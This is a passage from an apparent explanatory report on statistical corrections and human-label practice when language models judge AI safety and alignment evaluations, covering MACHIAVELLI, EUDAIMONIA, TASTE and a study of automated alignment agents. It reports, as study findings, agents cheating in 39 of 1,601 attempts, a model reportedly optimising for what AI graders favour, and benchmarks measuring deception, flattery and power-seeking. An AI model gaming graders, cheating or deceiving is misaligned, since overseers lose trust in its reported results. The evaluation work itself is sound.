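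On a dataset of replies from the model Alpaca-7B, with Llama 3.3 70B judging their safety, the method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best unbiased methods, which is like having 10% more human labels. A version that groups replies by the judge's confidence and corrects each group separately cut the error by more than 30% when human labels were scarcest. These gains are consistent with the ceiling that Dorner and colleagues proved, because that ceiling applies to unbiased estimates that ignore such groupings.

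If a company fixes the judge's error rates at the wrong values, the estimate stays biased however many labels it collects, and an unbiased method eventually becomes more accurate. Using the human sample to set limits on the error rates reduces this risk because the limits tighten as the sample grows. When failures are rare, a wrong false-alarm rate distorts the estimate most, so a company measuring unsafe replies also needs enough safe replies in its human sample.

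### Ranking measures

Search evaluations need an extra step because people label individual documents, but the score is calculated for each query. Precision@4, for example, is the share of a query's top four results that are relevant. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) has a judge estimate the probability that each top result is relevant. Averaging the four probabilities gives the judge's estimate for the query, and the correction then compares scores for whole queries.

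On a public shopping-search dataset, 30 human annotations gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 queries cut it to 3.50. Standard error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so that reduction is equivalent to adding about 18 human annotations. The model labels cost $946, but Divekar found that 3,000 queries worked almost as well, which would cost about $47.

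Amazon, where Divekar works, also tried the method on a live search system. Experts spent two hours labelling 100 items, and the judge labelled 8,400. The corrected scores put two new versions ahead of the existing system, while the judge's labels alone could not separate the three. An A/B test, which shows different versions to different customers, confirmed the order, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. The test is useful evidence because customers' behaviour didn't depend on the judge. But three systems have only six possible orders, so one correct prediction is modest support. The published comparison also doesn't show whether the 100 human labels would have been enough without the judge.

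### Human samples that aren't random

All the corrections except the sensitivity-specificity formula assume that the human-labelled items resemble the rest. Companies often break this assumption for good reasons. For example, if unsafe replies are rare, a team may build a sample in which half the replies are unsafe so that its annotators see enough of them.

On a sample of 200 unsafe and 200 safe replies, the company's judge would miss 75 of the unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 5 safe ones, so its rate would be 17.5 points too low. Adding that difference to the judge's 12% gives 29.5%, nearly double the true rate. The older formula gives 15.8%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Lee and colleagues show this advantage in simulations, and it is the best reason to accept the formula's wider intervals. The formula fails if the extra unsafe replies are unusually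 blatant, because the judge will then detect more of them than it would in ordinary traffic.

A better design is to sample replies for human labeling with known probabilities, for example one in five of those the judge flagged and one in fifty of the rest. The company can then weight each human label to undo the uneven sampling. Chen and colleagues give a general form of the correction that includes this weighting.

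Engineers must also keep the human sample out of prompt tuning. If they adjust the prompt until the judge agrees with people on those 400 replies, its error on them will be smaller than on the other 5,000, and the correction will be too small.

### Human labels from older systems

Reusing human labels from old chatbots' replies can give a wrong estimate of how often a new chatbot is unsafe. Suppose the company's next chatbot is also unsafe 16% of the time, but its unsafe replies are subtler and the judge detects only 40% of them instead of 62.5%. The judge flags 8.4% of the new chatbot's replies. With the old labels, the plain correction estimates that 12.4% are unsafe, and the sensitivity-specificity formula estimates 10.0%. With either estimate, the company would wrongly announce that the new chatbot is safer.

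Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case on real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges' raw labels put it 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of each judge's sensitivity and specificity put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points under one judge and 22 under the other. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong answer would have looked conclusive. Separate human labels for each model and a weighted correction restored the right order, but exaggerated Gemma's lead to about 14 points.

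The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The formula magnifies such a mismatch because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was below 0.2 for Gemma's answers. Fiedler recommends reporting this number for every system, with a confidence interval. But a similar value for two systems isn't enough to justify sharing labels. On mathematics questions, the difference in this value was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction produced a clear gap between two models that were practically tied.

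*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that this can happen even when both systems answer identical prompts, because a new system may write in a style that the judge treats differently. It proposes testing each new system by checking, on fresh human labels, whether the average error left after the old correction is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator should recalibrate or make no claim about the system's absolute score. Either way, the company has to collect some new human labels, which reduces the expected saving.

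Fixed answer keys are easier to maintain. When the company tests moderation filters on the same set of replies, it can reuse the human labels for every future filter, because they describe the replies. It only has to recalculate the correction for each filter.

### A judge that changes between samples

The two sets of judge labels must come from the same judge. If the provider updates the model after it labels the 400 replies, and the new version flags 15% of the 5,000, the company will add the old 4 points and report 19% instead of 16%.

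The human labels remain valid, so the company only has to run the new version on the 400 replies and measure its error again. Translating old scores into new ones is less reliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) fitted such translations on 40 items that both versions had scored. The translations modestly improved predictions for a judge from the Qwen family and made them worse for one from the Gemma family.

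A company also has to notice when the judge changes. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) keeps a fixed set of human-labelled items and has the current judge rescore some of them at regular intervals. A decline in the product can't affect these items, so a change in the gap between judge and human labels points to the judge. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, and correctly identified a stricter judging prompt as the cause in 110 of 120. Li uses a statistical test that stays valid however often the results are checked. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new item, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. The fixed items can become dated, however, and the method would miss a change that affects only newer kinds of reply.

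### Human labels that follow the model's

The correction shifts the estimate to match the human labels, so any error in those labels stays in the result, including errors that annotators share with the judge. Annotators will share more of the judge's errors if they see its verdict before giving their own.

Suppose the annotators in the worked example see the judge's verdicts and accept half of its 24 misses as safe. They mark 52 replies as unsafe instead of 64, and the correction shrinks from 4 points to 1. The company reports 13%, with a standard error of only 1.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 10.6% to 15.4%, which excludes the true rate. Showing annotators the verdicts has made the estimate less accurate but apparently more precise. An effect of this size is plausible, because annotators in Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's experiment on vaccine conversations moved a long way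 towards GPT-4's suggestions.

If the annotators accepted every verdict, the company would report 12% with a standard error of half a point, as if it had collected no human labels. Arawjo considers perfect agreement on a small sample suspicious, and suggests adding two invented disagreements for each system, one in each direction, so that the calculation allows for errors by the judge. This widens the interval but leaves the estimate at 12%. The only way to recover the missed replies is to have people label the sample again without seeing the verdicts.

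## How alignment and safety evaluations use model labels today

All of these corrections need human labels, which are scarce in many evaluations of harm, honesty and values. Safety researchers began relying on model labels before language models could produce good ones, because they had adopted a free online classifier as their standard measure of toxicity.

### The Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the Perspective API in 2017. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) sorted 223 papers that had used Perspective. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, and the other 140 used it as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data.

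RealToxicityPrompts, a popular dataset from 2020, uses toxicity scores from Perspective as reference labels. It contains 100,000 sentences chosen by those scores, 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, with each sentence split into a prompt and a continuation. Evaluators give a language model the prompts and use Perspective to score its output. Perspective's scores therefore determine which items are in the test, how they are labelled and how the model's answers are graded.

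Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, often without telling users. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same sentences with Perspective in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). The number of sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

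The change also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored 37 language models at different times, each with whatever version of Perspective was running. The newer version was more lenient, so recently scored models looked less toxic than those scored earlier, even when their text was equally toxic. HELM was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs, but the toxicity rates of 13 models changed, causing 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

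The study compares versions of Perspective only with each other, so it can't show which was closer to human opinion. Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. Human labels on those texts, like the ones Li uses to detect a changed judge, would also show whether a change to Perspective was an improvement.

Hartmann and colleagues describe circular evaluation in much of this research. Researchers used Perspective's scores to train toxicity classifiers and less toxic language models, then used Perspective to grade them. Developers also removed text from their training data if Perspective flagged it. Perspective flags African-American English and writing about LGBTQ people too often, so this filtering removes too much of both. A model trained on what remains may rarely produce such text and will get a better toxicity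 score as a result. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this circularity is qualitative, and nobody has measured how much it distorted published results.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026. From then on, nobody will be able to recheck an old score or compare a new model with old results on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. They recommend using the saved scores only for historical comparison, and using human labels in new evaluations where possible.

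### MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, released in 2023, tests whether AI agents behave unethically when they pursue a goal. An agent plays text adventure games, choosing each action from a list and earning points for achievements. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the benchmark's size at 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes. The labels, which serve as a fixed answer key, record when an action gains power, reduces other characters' well-being or commits one of 13 ethical violations, such as deception, stealing or killing. An evaluator adds up the labels along the agent's path and scales the total so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

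A language model wrote the answer key for the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, according to *porting machiavelli to inspect*, a LessWrong post by a developer who rebuilt the benchmark for Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework. The post adds that the labels correlated well with a human-written gold set. An overall correlation is reassuring, but anyone measuring deception also needs the agreement figures for deception.

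Mujtaba and colleagues describe the labels they used as gold-standard annotations by experts. This may be true of the human set used for validation, but probably not of the whole benchmark. At half a minute per scene, roughly the pace of TREC's assessors, one person would need almost 4,800 hours to label every scene once. Papers that cite the results can also leave out where the labels came from. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) uses MACHIAVELLI as evidence that models such as GPT-4 deceive in pursuit of goals, in a passage that doesn't mention who or what labelled the deception.

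Mujtaba and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the labels and used them to steer agents away from violations. In ten games outside the classifiers' training data, steering an agent away from killing cut its killing score from 162 to 50. These games were a fair test of whether the method generalises, but if the same language model labelled both sets of games and tends to miss killings that a story only implies, the classifiers will learn to miss them too, and the final score won't count them.

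### Who writes the labels now

Four papers from 2026 show the range of current practice. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests Chinese-language chatbots and safety judges against labels that several models wrote together. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tests safety judges against human labels. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study partly from Anthropic, uses public benchmarks and a model-graded audit to score AI agents' attempts to fix ten alignment failures.

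| Study | Who or what writes the labels | Human labels or checks | Main claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 270 replies, each labelled by two people | Newer chatbots have improved, but unevenly |
| Yang and colleagues | Several models | Three experts audited some of the labels blind | No safety judge is best on every measure |
| Alloula and colleagues | Professional annotators | All 973 prompts in two in-house datasets | Judges rarely adapt to a new safety policy |
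| Chen and colleagues | Existing answer keys and LLM judges | About 25 examples and 25 responses read per benchmark | AI agents can reduce all ten failures |

Evaluators have good reasons to use models as labelers. Huang and colleagues needed more than 91,000 verdicts, and every chatbot they add will need another 3,147. A model can apply one rubric to all of them, and another model can later rescore the same replies. Models also spare people from reading disturbing material. Pozzobon and colleagues cite research showing that highly toxic text can do annotators lasting psychological harm. Alloula and colleagues gave their annotators extra pay and access to mental health support, and let them skip any item that distressed them. Skipping protects annotators but can leave the worst material without human labels, so evaluators should report how many items people skipped.

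### What 90 human-labelled items can show

EUDAIMONIA contains 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each message might lead a chatbot to break one or more of nine rules, such as not flattering the user and not claiming to have feelings. Checking each reply against the relevant rules gives 3,147 checks per chatbot, and in each check Claude Opus 4.6 labels whether the reply breaks the rule. Among 26 chatbots, the share of checks that found a violation ranged from 13.8% for Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for Grok-3.

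To validate the judge, six members of the research group labelled 90 replies, two per reply. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa = 0.71), and the paired annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa = 0.76). Huang and colleagues concluded that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other.

Ninety items are enough to show that the judge isn't guessing and broadly follows the rubric, but not that it is as good as a person. If the items were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement would run from about 78% to 92%. The sample is also too small to break down by rule or chatbot. Spread evenly, it would contain ten items per rule and three or four per chatbot, too few to show whether the judge is stricter with some chatbots than with others.

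Huang and colleagues did a second check on 180 new replies, 20 for each rule. The overall gap was wider than in the first check, with a kappa of 0.65 for the judge and 0.73 between people. The results varied a lot by rule.

| What the chatbot must not do | Two people agree | Claude Opus 4.6 agrees with a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invent a personal life | 95% | 97.5% |
| Express emotions | 85% | 92.5% |
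| Prolong the conversation unnecessarily | 95% | 82.5% |
| Defer to a user who is wrong | 80% | 70% |
| Flatter the user | 90% | 70% |
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% |

Flattery was one of the most common violations, found in 54% of checks on average, but the judge's verdicts on flattery were among its least reliable. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better, each agreeing with people on flattery 65% of the time. With only 20 replies per rule, these percentages are rough. GPT-5.4's overall kappa fell from 0.60 in the first check to 0.44 in the second, which shows how much a small sample and its mix of items can affect the result.

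Neither check could find violations that the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, missed when the benchmark was built. The benchmark tests replies to a message against a rule only if Opus judged that one of three older chatbots broke that rule in its reply. If Opus doesn't recognise some kind of flattery, messages that provoke only that kind have no flattery test, and annotators who label replies drawn from the existing tests will never judge the replies to them for flattery. To find such gaps, people would have to check replies against rules for which Opus had found no violation.

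The ranking of chatbots hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude as the judge. This is good evidence that Claude didn't greatly favour Anthropic's own models, although all three judges may share other errors. The gap between Grok-3 and Grok-4.7 is so large that it would remain even if many labels were wrong, but the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 (30.8%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (28.6%) might not. Confirming that smaller gap would require human labels on both models' replies.

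### Safety judges that don't follow the policy

A judge can agree with human labels without applying the policy it was given, if the policy happens to match what it learned in training. Alloula and colleagues tested this with 13 judges, including three specialised safety models. Professional annotators had labelled each prompt's topic and severity separately, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under different policies.

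Removing the policy from the judges' instructions barely affected their accuracy. The researchers then changed the policy. One version made every mention of sexual content unsafe and every mention of self-harm safe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even in a neutral request for information. On prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%.

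The judges seemed to understand the new rules, because they changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers called the two categories "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety. On prompts containing recent slang or events, a short explanation raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. The judges can therefore use context, but they resist instructions that conflict with their safety training. Alloula and colleagues suggest that this resistance may be by design in the specialised models. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may be more flexible.

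A company with an unusual policy should therefore measure agreement on a set that includes replies that would get different verdicts under its policy and a typical one, rather than on ordinary replies alone. It can also reverse one rule in the prompt and count how many of the affected verdicts change.

Yang and colleagues compared seven safety judges on Chinese text. They wrote 538 questions and statements based on an internal safety policy, reworded them to disguise their intent, and collected 37,660 replies from four chatbots. Several models labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or disputed. To audit the labels, three experts judged some of the replies without seeing the models' labels. No judge both caught the most unsafe replies and raised the fewest false alarms.

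The "disputed" label usefully preserves some uncertainty, but models still assigned most of the reference labels. Outsiders can recompute the scores from the published data, but they can't check the labels against the policy, because the policy and the labelling prompts are private.

Errors in the answer key matter most for the original, undisguised prompts, where unsafe replies were rare. Each chatbot gave between 5 and 18 unsafe replies out of 538 (0.93% to 3.35%), so mislabelling a few could change which chatbot looks safest.

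### Why alignment traits are harder to label

In many safety evaluations, the labelling model and the system under test have learned similar policies. Alloula and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others worked together on a standard list of hazards, and that developers' safety policies have much in common. This makes shared errors likely even between models from different companies. Suppose two companies train their models to treat an answer as safe if it includes a warning. When one model judges the other, it will pass dangerous answers that carry warnings, which are the kind the other model has learned to write.

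Serious harms are also rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose 50 of 10,000 chatbot replies are unsafe, and a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It flags about 145 replies, of which 45 are unsafe, so the measured rate is 1.4% when the true rate is 0.5%. If the company then halves the number of unsafe replies to 25, the judge flags about 122, and the measured rate falls by only 15%.

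Many alignment labels are partly opinions. Whether praise counts as flattery depends on the listener, and whether a question about alcohol is unsafe depends on the country. Six members of one research group can check that a judge model follows their rubric, but they can't show that chatbot users would agree with its labels.

The labelling model may also have the trait it is supposed to detect, and it is unclear whether this makes it a less accurate judge. In EUDAIMONIA, GPT models failed to make clear that they were AI in 67% of the relevant checks, compared with 36% for Claude models. GPT-5.4 also agreed with people less often than Claude Opus 4.6 did when judging this rule (60% against 80%), as one would expect if models were less accurate at detecting violations they often commit. But Claude Opus 4.6 often imitated human speech in longer conversations, and it agreed with people about the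 rule against this more often than they agreed with each other (82.5% against 75%). The samples are small, and the violation rates are based on Claude's own verdicts.

### Scoring the automated alignment researchers

All of these difficulties bear on the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to improve other models' behaviour and received scores for their success. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, invented training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each failure, they tried a method, saw its scores on three to five measures taken from public benchmarks, and tried again. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

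(trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model whose score rose from 0.60 to 0.80 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not seen and with Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one model invents a scenario and talks to the system under test, and a judge model grades the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles. The best methods beat the untrained model on all ten unseen benchmarks and in nearly all the audits.

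Only some of these scores were based on human labels. Some benchmarks compare answers with a fixed key, and others use an LLM judge. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses, and required the reference labels they read to be accurate. This check would catch a badly broken benchmark, but even if all 25 labels were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. When a benchmark's own judge was too slow to run, they used a stronger model and checked that it reproduced the original judge's grades, which shows only that the two models agreed. The description of the Petri audits mentions no comparison with human grades.

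Two of the three measures that the agents optimised came from MACHIAVELLI, and the unseen test of power-seeking used other MACHIAVELLI games. Success on those games shows that the improvement carries over to new stories, but the test can miss labelling errors that both sets of games may share. Petri is a better check because its judge did not help write those labels.

Label errors probably don't explain most of the gains, since the methods also worked under different graders, in new formats and on larger models. The size of the gains is less certain, because the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the method with the best of so many noisy scores overstates how well it works. Such a search can also favour methods that exploit a judge's consistent mistakes.

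In a further experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to raise the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65%, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released. Because Petri, a model-graded audit, was both the training target and the measure of success, the scores can't show how much of the improvement people would notice.

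Model labels also support the study's finding about cheating. An automated monitor scanned the records of 1,601 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the flagged records and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4% of all attempts). The agents also ran on Opus 4.8, so the model was reviewing its own attempts. The figure excludes any cheating that the monitor missed.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving both wrongly confident that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues argue that their task is safer to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgment, decide whether a fix works. Fixed benchmarks stop an agent from persuading a reviewer with a mistaken argument, but they don't protect against systematic errors in the labels.

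A direct test would have people grade conversations with the original and trained models without knowing which was which. The study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate and five minutes per conversation, grading 50 conversations per model for each of the ten failures, or 1,000 in total, would cost about $12,500.

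## Which human-labelled data to hold out, and how to keep it independent

Most AI developers could pay people to grade 1,000 conversations but not to supply every label in a large safety evaluation, so they need to decide which labels are worth paying for. A held-out human set consists of human-labelled items that a team keeps out of training, prompt tuning and relabelling, and uses only to check an evaluation. Much of it should be a random sample of the items the evaluation covers, and the rest should be items on which a model's mistakes are likely to go unnoticed.

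### Items that need people

Items about opinions and values need human labels most, because a model can only predict people's answers. Each item needs many annotators from the population whose opinion matters, so a few items can use up a lot of the budget.

Rare harms also need people, who should read some of the replies that the model called safe as well as those it flagged.

A labelling model that did well on last year's chatbots may do worse on this year's. Dietz argues that this can happen even if the labelling model and the new system are unrelated, because a model can only tell systems apart on qualities it recognises. Once the best systems satisfy everything it checks, it will score them alike even if people could see a difference. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for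 an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. New systems may also have learned to get high scores from AI graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one commentator's impression, but an evaluation that uses only AI graders could not test it.

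Dietz and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several models and leaving out any that are related to the system under test. This reduces favouritism but not the errors that unrelated models share. People should therefore also label a random sample of the items on which the models agree, even though skipping those items would save money.

The labelling model may handle some groups or languages badly. If 2% of the conversations with a company's chatbot are in Yoruba, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of them, too few to reveal a problem. The company should sample those conversations separately and hire annotators who speak Yoruba.

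### When something other than a person should decide

Some items have a better reference than human judgement. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a mathematical proof, and a test suite can show whether a program gives the right output. For these items, people are more useful for checking the specification. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Brunello and colleagues found that over 40% of the translations from English into logic were wrong in the two datasets they checked. Similarly, a test suite covers only the cases that somebody thought to test.

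Questions with a checkable final answer can stay useful even when the system under test is faster than the experts who wrote them. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with literature search and code, got 98% of the final answers right for under $3 each, and nobody had to judge its reasoning to score it. But it missed only one question, so the set can barely measure further improvement.

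Observed outcomes can also serve as reference labels. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses a biology experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the labels don't depend on any model's output and are unlikely to be in the tested model's training data. But the set is so small that a model scoring 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, if each result were scored as right or wrong.

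### What TASTE found

Many questions in alignment research have no such anchor. One is whether a proposed project is worth doing, which matters if AI systems are to choose their own safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict experienced researchers' judgements of such proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues selected pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with "strong" confidence, after discussion. That researcher's preference became the reference label. After limiting how often any proposal could appear, they had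 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Nearly all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce. To estimate how well a person would do, the team compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the labeller's discussion, and found 77% agreement. Agreement was 83% in a stricter comparison that used only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

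With so few pairs, the 17-point gap between Fable 5 and people has a margin of error of about 13 points, even if each pair is treated as independent. The true margin is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Baig and colleagues point out that two of the models that scored near chance, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. A model can therefore do very well on such tests and still fail to predict these preferences. With only 92 pairs, though, small differences between models mean little.

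An answer key generated by the models would have hidden all this. If Fable 5 had supplied the labels, it would have scored 100%, while the researchers' original labels would have scored 60%. A reader would have concluded that the researchers had poor judgement.

Using another model's labels might not have helped, because some of the errors were systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same prompt, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its prompt, although the rubric told them not to. Hiding the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Models that shared this bias would have produced the same wrong labels.

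TASTE has limits as a template for other held-out sets. Its labels cover only the clearest preferences. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, close to chance, so for most pairs they had little shared opinion for a model to match. A team that filters its items this way should also keep an unfiltered random sample to measure how often labellers agree. The ten researchers came from two organisations, and a model wrote and helped to select the proposals. If Opus 4.6 screened out a kind of proposal that experts would have liked, the researchers never saw it.

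### Rules of custody

Human labels stay independent only if the team protects them before, during and after labelling. Annotators should record their own judgement before they see a model's answer or discuss the item with each other. The people who check the labels should not have taken part in the discussion. TASTE followed this order.

The team should keep every annotator's label, including labels for items it later drops. In TASTE, this makes it possible to question one of the paper's recommendations. The figures for each stage suggest that confidence filtering accounted for most of the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which Baig and colleagues credit to discussion and filtering together. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after it. Among strong-confidence ratings, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with about 70 comparisons at each stage, a rise of that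 size could easily be chance.

Nobody who trains a model or writes its prompts should have access to the held-out set. If a team uses some human-labelled items as examples in a prompt, it should split the data so that closely related items stay together. Baig and colleagues put all the proposals for a given prompt on the same side of the split. Even so, models often learned from the examples which techniques particular researchers liked, rather than how to judge proposals.

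In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark with a similar barrier inside the dataset. Models pick the better of two designs or products. Panels of at least three experts write the answer key, and cheap labels based on online engagement never enter it. The team also found that the better item was on the same side in about 92% of pairs, so a model could have scored about 92% by always choosing that side. Secrecy would not have fixed this leak, so they removed it by assigning sides at random.

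Outsiders can't check secret labels. Baig and colleagues compromise by sharing TASTE with safety researchers who ask for it. A team can also publish its annotation guidelines, a few sample items and a cryptographic hash of the label file. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and an altered file would produce a different one, so an auditor who later gets access can confirm that the labels are unchanged. Running a test through a company's servers still reveals the items to that company, though not the labels, so the team should get a written promise that the company won't store the items.

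Held-out items become less secret with use, and new systems produce new kinds of output, so the team should add fresh items in every evaluation cycle, as Dietz recommends. Keeping some old items for one more cycle lets the team check whether a change in scores comes from the systems or from the new items. It can then publish the retired items. The team should keep the original release of every version in a read-only archive, along with a record of each label's source. Someone other than the people relabelling the data should run the archive.

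The rule that annotators must work unaided is the hardest to enforce, and there is no standard way to check it. For small, important sets, the simplest approach is to have people work in a supervised room or on a computer without access to a chatbot. Online, the team can log copying and pasting, and include a few items on which popular models make a recognisable mistake that careful people avoid. An annotator who repeats several of those mistakes has probably consulted a model. TASTE's recorded discussions also offer some protection, because researchers had to defend their ratings to a colleague, which is hard to do without reading the proposal.

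### How many labels, and what they cost

The size of each part depends on what the team wants to learn from it. To estimate a rate of about 16% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, the moderation company needs

1.96² × 0.16 × 0.84 / 0.03² = 574 randomly chosen replies.

Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many.

If the company expects to find almost no errors, it can use a simpler calculation. Suppose 1% of a model's "safe" labels are wrong. The chance that 300 random checks would find no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If people check 300 labels at random and find no errors, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels checked, as long as none are wrong. A single error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

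A limit of 1% may be too high. If a chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day that the model labels safe, as many as 1,000 of them could be unsafe. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 replies and finding none unsafe.

A modest held-out set for the moderation company might look like this:

| Part of the set | Items | People per item | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
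| Random replies | 574 | 3 | An unsafe rate near 16%, to within 3 points |
| Random replies that every labelling model calls safe | 300 | 3 | If none is unsafe, an error rate below about 1% |
| Random replies from one new chatbot | 200 | 3 | An unsafe rate near 16%, to within 5 points |
| Random replies in one poorly served language | 200 | 3 | The same, for that language |
| Replies that some users may find offensive | 20 | 100 | The share of people who object to each reply, to within 10 points |

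This comes to 1,294 items and 5,822 labels. The 20 offensive replies take up more than a third of the labels, because the margin for each one depends on how many people read it. Adding a second annotator to a factual item helps catch mistakes, but it doesn't make the sample of items larger.

Prices per label vary too much to base a budget on. TASTE's timetable implies about 90 hours of rating and discussion. Those hours would cost $13,500, or $25 for each researcher's rating of a proposal, at the $150 an hour that the August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers paid its human researchers. TREC's relevance labels cost 17 cents each. Most of the difference comes from the time each item takes, and much of the rest comes from hourly pay, which works out to about $21 for TREC's assessors.

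At a minute per label, the company's set would take 97 hours to label. That would cost about $2,100 at TREC's hourly rate and $14,600 at the researchers' rate, not counting recruitment, training and writing good guidelines. Long conversations could easily take five times as long to read.

### Work that people can't judge

Human labels could limit evaluation once AI systems are better than the annotators. If every expert misses a fatal flaw in a research proposal and a model finds it, an expert-written key will count the model's answer as wrong. Soboroff's ceiling argument against model-written keys also applies to keys written by people.

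A ceiling doesn't necessarily spoil a ranking. Suppose two systems answer the same yes/no items, and people label a share *a* of the items on which the systems disagree correctly, whichever system is right. Then

measured gap = true gap × (2*a* − 1)

If people are right on 90% of those items, a true gap of 5 points shows up as 4, and the evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many items to detect it. At 60%, the gap shows up as 1 point and detecting it takes about 25 times as many items. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which system is better, and below 50% the worse system scores higher. The objection is therefore decisive when people do no better than chance on the items that separate the best systems. These will often be the hardest items, so people could do that badly on them and still be accurate overall.

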